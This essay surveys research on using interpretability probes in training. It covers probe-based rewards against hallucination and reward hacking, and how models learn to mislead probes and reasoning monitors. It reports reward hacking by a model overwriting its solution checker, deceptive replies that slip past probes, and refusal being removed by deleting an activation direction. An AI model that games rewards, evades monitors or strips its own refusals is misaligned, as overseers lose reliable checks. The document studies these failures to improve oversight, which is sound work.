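One way to keep drift out of the reward is to compute the reading on a model that doesn't train. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as facts, in Gemma 3 12B. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In their method:

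1. Two probes find factual claims in a reply and estimate which are false.
2. The model receives each suspicious claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original model processes the retraction or correction, and further probes on the copy's activations score it.
4. Reinforcement learning uses this score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance that the original model gives in writing.

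The reading is now D(h₀(y)), where h₀(y) is the frozen copy's activation on the text y. It depends only on the text, so changes to the trained model's own activations can't affect it unless they change the text. Training can still push the model toward texts that the probe misjudges, and the ratings for clarity and relevance are meant to make that harder.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model writing fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the reply as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the reply more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, the original model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained model made about as many factual claims per reply as before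 (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the probes. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates were essentially the same. This result is consistent with the level-set argument but doesn't follow from it. The frozen copy removes the incentive to change activations, but ordinary drift could still have ruined the probes.

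The model could easily find an honest response in this task, because it could say when it didn't know a fact. The researchers acknowledge that further optimisation might still teach the model to exploit the probe. Developers may want to use the method despite this risk, partly because it is cheaper. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a large model with web search.

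### Accurate probes as bad rewards

A probe's accuracy on existing replies is a poor guide to how it will work as a reward. In experiments by ariaw and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems in an environment where it could also overwrite the function that checked its solutions. Overwriting the function is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Without any intervention, every run learned to hack within about 100 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time.

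A penalty based on a probe that was only about 80% accurate eliminated the hacking in all runs, and did better than a monitor that had access to the right answer but had been degraded to 90% accuracy. The researchers speculate that the probe may detect early signs of hacking. They also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* extends such tests to medical conversations and biographies, and notes that general understanding of how to use monitors in training is limited.

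Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report the opposite case in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

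Policy gradient sends no gradient through the probe in this setup, so avoiding that gradient isn't enough to stop a model from learning to mislead the probe. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models can also learn to mislead a monitor that reads their written reasoning, though no gradient passes through that monitor either. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that rewarding the behaviour a probe detects can change a model's activations as well as its text.

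### The dispute over using interpretability in training

The AI safety researcher Eziezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" in a 2025 essay. He argued that developers should train on a model's outputs and use the tools that inspect its internal processes only to check for misbehaviour, because training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them and leaves the developer without an independent check.

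Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, accepts this argument for the obvious case but defends research into a different design. He thinks human compassion depends on something similar to a detector in the training loop. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even far away, so some innate part of the brain must respond to the content of their beliefs. On this account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that trigger it, so it creates no direct pressure to hide them.

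Byrnes qualified this in February 2026 by noting that if a plan to deceive without triggering the detector arises by chance, the reward will still reinforce it. The separation only keeps the reward from directly creating such a plan. Byrnes also points out that current language models don't store beliefs and desires separately, so this defence doesn't apply to them.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a 2026 forum essay, agrees with Yudkowsky but argues that, for language models, different methods may reduce bad behaviour and interpretability at very different rates. If an accurate probe clears 16 of 32 sampled replies, nearly all of those 16 are free of reward hacking, so reinforcement learning mostly rewards good behaviour. Passing a gradient through the probe is much worse, because rotating one representation is easier than changing a complicated behaviour. In the comments,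 the author ranks a probe on a frozen copy as safer than a probe on the model itself, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires as safer still.

The experiments broadly support the distinction between gradients and rewards, but the argument about 32 replies holds only near the start of training. In the example with a small KL coefficient, deceptive replies that the probe missed rose from 2.5% to 73.2% of all replies, although the probe had caught 95% of deceptive replies at the start. The essay concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent model that reasons about how to mislead the probe.

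A commenter on the essay proposed a way to compare training on a detector with using it only as a test. Suppose a developer trains a model without using the detector, discards it if the detector finds misbehaviour, and tries again. Each attempt is aligned with probability p_a, misaligned and caught with probability p_c, or misaligned and missed with probability p_u. The model that finally passes is misaligned with probability

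p_u / (1 − p_c)

Suppose training without the detector produces an aligned model with probability 0.60, a misaligned model that the detector catches with probability 0.35, and a misaligned model that it misses with probability 0.05. If the developer discards every model the detector catches, the chance that a remaining model is misaligned is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. Training on the detector is better only if it produces an undetectably misaligned model less often than that. If it made half of the models that the test would have caught aligned and the other half undetectable, the figure would be 22.5%. The essay's author objected that classifying whole models this way makes little sense, because a single model has a mixture of good and bad tendencies. The comparison also assumes that a developer is able to discard models. Still, it shows that a developer who trains on a detector loses the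 detector's value as a test.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simply passing a gradient through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. Similarly, it says that deleting a concept's direction from every gradient fails to block the concept if the training data require it, because the model eventually finds another way to represent the concept. The essay proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has a commercial interest in whether this training works, although it has also published experiments that others can check.

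How well that proposal works depends on how different the two sets are. If two probes have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.25, a shift along the first direction that lowers the first reading by 4 lowers the second by only 1. The second probe remains mostly useful against that shift. It offers much less protection against a change in the text that makes both probes wrong, or against drift that leaves no sign of hardcoding in anything general deception probes measure. Two detectors with nearly perpendicular directions can still miss the same cases if they were trained on similar examples.

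Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a more limited position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda doesn't know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to do the research that could settle the question. This position is compatible with much of what Mowshowitz fears, because experimenting on a small model doesn't make the tools a developer uses to check a deployed model less reliable.

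The harmfulness study presents its results as evidence against a blanket ban. They support that conclusion for a property that people can label in advance and a short period of training, but they are weaker evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has labelled. Another commenter on the 2026 essay suggested a use of detectors that avoids most of the problem. The developer watches the reading for reward hacking during training but keeps it out of the reward. If the reading rises, the developer stops training, finds the tasks that the model has learned to cheat on, fixes them, and restarts from a point before the cheating began. Undetected hacking could still arise by chance, but the reward wouldn't favour it over hacking that the detector catches.

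## When does the property have too few dimensions for the argument?

Models trained through a frozen probe stayed harmful because the harm could continue while the probe's reading fell. Some properties do not allow this. If a detector reads everything that a property depends on, two activations with the same reading either both have the property or both lack it, however large the level set is. "Too few dimensions" can mean either that the property depends on few directions or that the activations that have it form a small set.

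### Properties that depend on few directions

Let P(h) be 1 if the activation h has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property depends on m directions if

P(h) = g(Ah)

where A is a matrix with m rows and g is any function of m numbers. Movement at right angles to the rows of A then makes no difference to the property.

Suppose a linear detector returns D(h) = Wh and its row space contains every row of A. Each row of A is then a weighted sum of rows of W, so A = BW for some matrix B, and

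P(h) = g(BWh) = g(B · D(h))

The reading alone determines the property, so the property is the same everywhere on the level set. The persistence condition can therefore hold only if the user treats a reading as clean when the property is present at that reading, and a better threshold would fix that mistake.

Statisticians study the same situation under the name sufficient dimension reduction. Given predictors X and an outcome Y, they look for a few weighted sums of X that contain all its information about Y. A subspace is a dimension reduction subspace if, once we know the part of X inside it, the rest of X adds no information about Y. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) traces the idea to Ker-Chau Li's "effective dimension reduction space" of 1991. In the 1990s Dennis Cook defined the central subspace as the intersection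 of all dimension reduction subspaces. Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) notes that any subspace containing a dimension reduction subspace is also one. If the central subspace exists, a linear detector keeps all of X's information about Y exactly when its row space contains that subspace.

*Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) applies this theory to functions of the form g(Ah), called ridge functions. It notes that a central subspace, if one exists, is the only dimension reduction subspace of the smallest dimension. According to *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025), mild conditions guarantee that a central subspace exists, but without them the intersection of several dimension reduction subspaces can be too small to be one itself.

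For example, a network might store a bit y twice, as h = (y, y). Either entry is enough to know y, so each axis is a dimension reduction subspace, but the two axes share only the zero vector, which contains no information about y. A probe on the first entry is perfect on the activations the network normally produces, but it fails on (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. Statistical sufficiency depends on the distribution of activations, and training against a detector can change that distribution.

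### Why one discovered direction may not be the only one

Li's method for finding the directions is sliced inverse regression. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, sorts them into slices by the value of the outcome, and averages each slice. It then returns the directions along which these averages differ. A yes-or-no property gives only two slices, so the method can find at most one direction, even if the property depends on ten.

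It can also find no directions at all. Suppose two entries are each 1 or −1 and the property is present when they match. The averages are then the same with and without the property, so the method finds nothing, just as LEACE did. A related method, sliced average variance estimation, compares the spread within each slice instead of the averages. The covariance of the two entries is 1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent, so sliced average variance estimation finds both directions.

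Subtracting one average from another has the same limitation as sliced inverse regression. The subtraction always returns a single direction for each contrast, so its output is weak evidence of how many directions the property depends on. Researchers found most of the well-known directions in language models this way, including those for refusal and emergent misalignment.

### Properties with a small set of realisations

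Suppose that the activations with the property form a smooth surface of dimension p, so that p numbers are enough to pick out one of them. Fixing k readings adds k equations, which leaves p − k dimensions of realisations at any regular reading that some realisation produces. The earlier count of d − k also included states that lack the property. If p is smaller than k, the readings that realisations can produce have zero volume among all possible readings, so an exact reading chosen at random almost certainly has no realisation.

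This result is much weaker when a threshold turns the readings into a verdict, because a verdict constrains the realisation less than exact readings do. If one realisation has readings well inside the clean region, so do all realisations close enough to it. The set of realisations with a clean verdict then has all p dimensions, however large k is, so having more than p readings doesn't protect a user who acts on verdicts.

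Low-dimensional sets of realisations are also less common than they may seem. If a property survives every sufficiently small change to the activation, the set of its realisations contains a small ball around each one, so p = d. For example, a model that is deceiving someone presumably still does so after one entry of the activation changes in the sixth decimal place. A small p is more plausible if we count only the activations that the network can produce. If those lie on a surface of dimension 50, p is at most 50.

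### Three small cases

If the property is h₁ > 0 and the detector reads h₁, all activations with the same reading agree on the property, and a threshold of 0 makes no errors. The realisations still fill half of the activation space, so p = 4096 in a model whose activations have 4096 entries. A property can therefore depend on one direction and have a very large set of realisations. If the user sets the threshold at 1, the detector misses every activation with h₁ between 0 and 1.

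The property h₁ + h₂ > 0 also depends on one direction, (1, 1), but the detector reads only h₁. The activations (−1, 3) and (−1, 0) therefore have the same reading, though only (−1, 3) has the property. If the two entries vary independently along identical bell curves centred on 0, a quarter of the activations with the property have a negative reading. For other directions, under the same assumption, the fraction is θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between the direction the detector reads and the one the property depends on. Reading both entries solves the problem only if the user keeps both values. If the user records only whether each entry is positive or negative, (−1, 3) and (−3, 1) look the same, although their sums are 2 and −2.

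Suppose the property is present only at the points (t, t², t³), and the detector reads the first two entries. The readings (2, 4) have exactly one realisation, (2, 4, 8), while (2, 5) has none. Almost every pair of readings is like (2, 5), as expected when p = 1 and k = 2. But if the user calls a result clean whenever both readings are below 1, every point on the curve with t between −1 and 1 gets the same clean verdict.

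### Facts about the output

Some facts about a model's output clearly meet the first definition. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the usual last step of a language model, which converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. In most models each token has its own vector u, and its score is the dot product of u with the rescaled activation h. The model therefore prefers "Yes" to "No" exactly when

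(u_Yes − u_No) · h > 0

A detector that reads this one direction can't be wrong about the comparison. Training may change the vectors, but the developer can copy the new ones from the weights without labelled examples.

Slightly different facts can need many more directions. For example, whether "Yes" is the most likely next token depends on comparing it with each of the other 131,071 tokens in the vocabulary, and the directions for those comparisons could easily span all 4096 dimensions.

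Checking a fact about a finished reply doesn't require activations. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A text search finds these phrases without error, but it can misidentify refusals, because a model can refuse without using them or use them and then help anyway. For this reason, Arditi and colleagues also used a second model to judge whether each reply was harmful.

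### The refusal direction and its revisions

Refusal is the best-known candidate for a property of a language model that depends on one direction. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each token position after the instruction. They then used 64 more instructions to choose the most effective of the resulting directions.

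Arditi and colleagues concluded that refusal is mediated by a one-dimensional subspace. The models they tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Deleting the chosen direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

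Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more directions using gradient descent. Their loss is lower when adding a direction causes refusal, and when deleting it stops refusal but leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged. They found sets of up to five perpendicular directions with these effects in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Mixtures of the directions with positive weights worked too, so each set spans a cone. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones of higher dimension, possibly because their activations have more entries.

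A cone of this kind doesn't establish that refusal depends on five directions. Suppose a model refuses whenever h₁ + h₂ > 1.5. It refuses at (1, 1), but setting either entry to 0 lowers the sum to 1 and stops the refusal. It doesn't refuse at (0, 0), but adding 2 to either entry makes it refuse. The two axes and all the directions between them pass both tests, although refusal depends only on the sum.

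Wollschläger and colleagues had noticed that deleting one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, so they also applied a stricter test, looking for directions whose deletion leaves the others unchanged throughout the network. They found several, though later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together had a larger effect, and deleting four or more had a larger effect than deleting the original difference of averages. This is good evidence that several mechanisms contribute to refusal, but it doesn't show how the network combines them. If the network adds their signals, a detector needs only the direction of the sum, but if any one signal is enough to cause refusal, the detector has to read them all.

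Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Their 11 categories include unsafe requests, requests with missing information, requests for things the model can't do, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that don't. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Adding almost any one of these directions with enough strength made three models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

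Deletion gave a different picture. The table shows the share of refusals of harmful prompts that each deletion turned into something else.

| Direction deleted | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed from all 11 categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

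A single underlying direction could account for much of this. Suppose refusal depends on a direction a, and a category's direction r has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. For an activation that lies along a, deleting r removes only 0.5² = 25% of the component along a, which may be too little to stop the refusal. Adding r raises that component by half the length we add, which can be as large as we like. Adding any category's direction would then cause refusal, even though deleting it would usually not prevent refusal. The mixed direction probably works better because averaging over categories brings it closer to a.

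This explanation doesn't account for the 13% to 31% of refusals that survive deletion of the mixed direction, or for why the added directions produce different kinds of refusal. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core of features common to all the categories and a long tail of features specific to a few.

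The number of directions depends on how finely we define the property, as Bechtel and Mundale would have expected. Whether the model refuses may depend almost entirely on one direction, but the kind of refusal and the reason for it depend on more than one.

### Harmfulness and refusal

People who build a detector from the refusal direction usually want to know whether a request is harmful, which turns out to be a separate property from whether the model refuses it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful instructions tended to lie near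 those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, they tended to lie near those for other accepted instructions. Similarly, activations for refused harmless instructions tended to lie near those for other harmless instructions at the end of the instruction, and near those for other refused instructions at the end of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Under the bell-curve assumption in the second small case, a detector that read one direction to find the other would get about 47% of cases wrong, barely better than guessing. Real activations have correlations that this assumption leaves out, since models refuse most harmful requests. A refusal probe can therefore look like a good harmfulness probe until it is tested on harmful requests that the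 model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They infer that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The test supports this inference less strongly than it supports a difference between the directions, because "No" is also a word of refusal. For a request about making a bomb, the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", as we would expect if it simply favours such words.

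Fine-tuning can also change the connection between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that in models trained to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal was largely unchanged but no longer led them to refuse. *HARC* (2026) instead describes fine-tuning that links the two directions so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. A detector of one property gives some information about the other before either kind of training, but how much it gives afterwards depends on the training.

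### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets develop very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If all such misbehaviour depended only on one direction, the level-set argument would not apply to a detector that read that direction.

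Some later work supports a shared route. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes themselves share low-dimensional subspaces. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far copying a head's output into the original model moved that model's activation towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's outputs, and compared this with doing the same for random heads from the same layers.

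| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned replies | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The results come from only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. The heads clearly matter, but between 11% and 23% of replies were still misaligned without their contribution, so they are not the only cause of the misalignment.

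All three datasets consist of advice, and the shared direction may depend on that. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned larger models on data in other formats. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from medical advice rewritten as computer code had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original advice.

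Li and colleagues also deleted directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Deleting the medical direction lowered the rate of misaligned replies from 4.48% to 1.30%, but deleting the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular and should barely affect each other, so the increase probably comes from effects in later layers. A detector built on the medical direction could well miss misalignment learned from code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also describes several "misaligned persona" features, although one of them, a toxic persona, stands out.

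Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The experiment ran the model on each reply twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so it had to cause the difference in activations. Nadaf computed a four-dimensional subspace from these differences in each of four domains, including code. The subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces.

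Nadaf found that code belongs to the shared structure, which seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues. But Nadaf measured how an unmodified model represents reckless speakers, while Li and colleagues measured what different fine-tuned models had learned. A model may have one general representation of recklessness and rely on it less when it is fine-tuned on bad code than on other bad examples.

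With the subspace added, the unmodified model gave misaligned replies up to 45.4% of the time. Nadaf also deleted the subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and the share of misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5%. This is the strongest evidence that a broad kind of misbehaviour can depend on a few directions out of 5120, though it comes from a single model.

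### Can training create new realisations?

The main objection is that all of these results concern particular weights. If the property is a behaviour, the rows of A are the directions that later layers use to produce it. Training changes those layers, so it can change A. Even if a frozen detector reads everything the behaviour depends on now, it may miss a direction that the behaviour comes to depend on after further training.

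The usual reply is that the direction may be a bottleneck. If many later parts of the network read the same direction, training can't move the signal elsewhere unless the parts that write it and all the parts that read it change together. Until they have all changed, the network does its task worse, so training may remove the property more easily than it moves the signal.

A made-up network shows how much this costs. An earlier layer writes a signal of 1 into h₁, and n later parts each read h₁ with a weight of 1 to do their jobs. The detector also reads h₁. To bring the reading to zero and keep every part working, training has to write some value u into h₂ and give each part a weight of 1/u on it. The squared distance that the weights travel is

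1 + u² + n/u²

The distance is smallest when u² = √n, where it equals √(1 + 2√n). That is about 1.7 with one reader and about 4.6 with 100 readers, whereas removing the signal takes a distance of 1. So a bottleneck puts the states that keep the property further away, but the distance grows slowly with the number of readers, because each reader can have a smaller weight when the signal in h₂ is stronger.

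Having more readers increases the weight change needed to move the signal, but it also makes the move start faster. Every reader with an error adds to the gradient on u, so early growth is faster by a factor of √n for the same error per reader. As in the earlier example with a single reader, u and the new reading weights can grow from small positive values but not from exactly zero. This example probably understates the weight change needed, because real networks rescale their activations between layers, which limits how much stronger one signal can become.

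Nadaf's experiment is some evidence for the bottleneck. The fine-tuning data rewarded bad advice throughout, and all the layers could adapt, yet the model didn't find another way to become broadly misaligned. But it also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this score isn't independent of the main result, because both come from the same ratings of alignment. The deletion might have removed the model's ability to represent a bad adviser at all, in which case the model had no misalignment to relocate.

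Nadaf also tried to edit the subspace out of the weights after fine-tuning. A small push in the misalignment direction then brought the misalignment back as easily as before, and about 97% of the newly measured subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to clear. These results don't establish that the property is confined to that subspace. The edited weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as random ones would, so the edit may have missed its target. The model also wasn't trained further after the edit, so the property had no opportunity to move to a different subspace.

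Other evidence favours the objection. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to give bad advice in one domain without becoming broadly misaligned, although the general solution is more stable and more efficient. So there are at least two ways to fit the same data, and training usually finds the general one. If a detector were used to penalise the general direction, that solution would have a higher loss, and training might find the narrow one instead. This could be an improvement for a developer worried about broad misalignment, but the model would still give bad advice and the detector would not register it.

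### An experiment to tell them apart

Researchers could test the bottleneck directly by training a model against a detector that reads every direction known to matter at one layer, at every token. The task should reward the property, so that the model does worse if it loses it, and people or a separate model should judge the behaviour from the replies alone. The penalty should bring the readings to the values that are normal for harmless replies, since a uniform shift could get them below a threshold. The researchers would run the training twice, once with all the layers after the detector frozen and once with those layers free to change.

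| Later layers frozen | Later layers free | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops | The bottleneck held for this amount of training |
| Behaviour stops | Behaviour continues | Later layers learned to read a new direction |
| Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues | The detector never read every direction that mattered |

If the behaviour continues, a refitted probe can suggest which direction now represents the property. Deleting that direction should then stop the behaviour, while deleting the old one should no longer have much effect. A bottleneck that holds for 50 training steps might fail after 5,000, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with longer runs and larger rewards for the property.

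Deleting a subspace during training, as Nadaf did, isn't a substitute for this experiment, because a penalty on a reading leaves the direction available and only raises the loss when the model uses it. Even similar interventions can have opposite effects. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning instead of deleting it. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, and they suggest the optimiser was compensating for the constant steering.

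Steering or deletion in a finished model tells us even less about what training would do, because the weights stay fixed. If adding a direction produces the behaviour, the direction overlaps with something that later layers use, as each axis does in the h₁ + h₂ example. If deleting it stops the behaviour, the current network depends on it. Neither result shows whether later layers could learn to use something else. A weak result can also mislead. When Nadaf deleted the persona subspace only after fine-tuning, just 36% of the misalignment disappeared, although deleting the same subspace from the start had prevented all of it.
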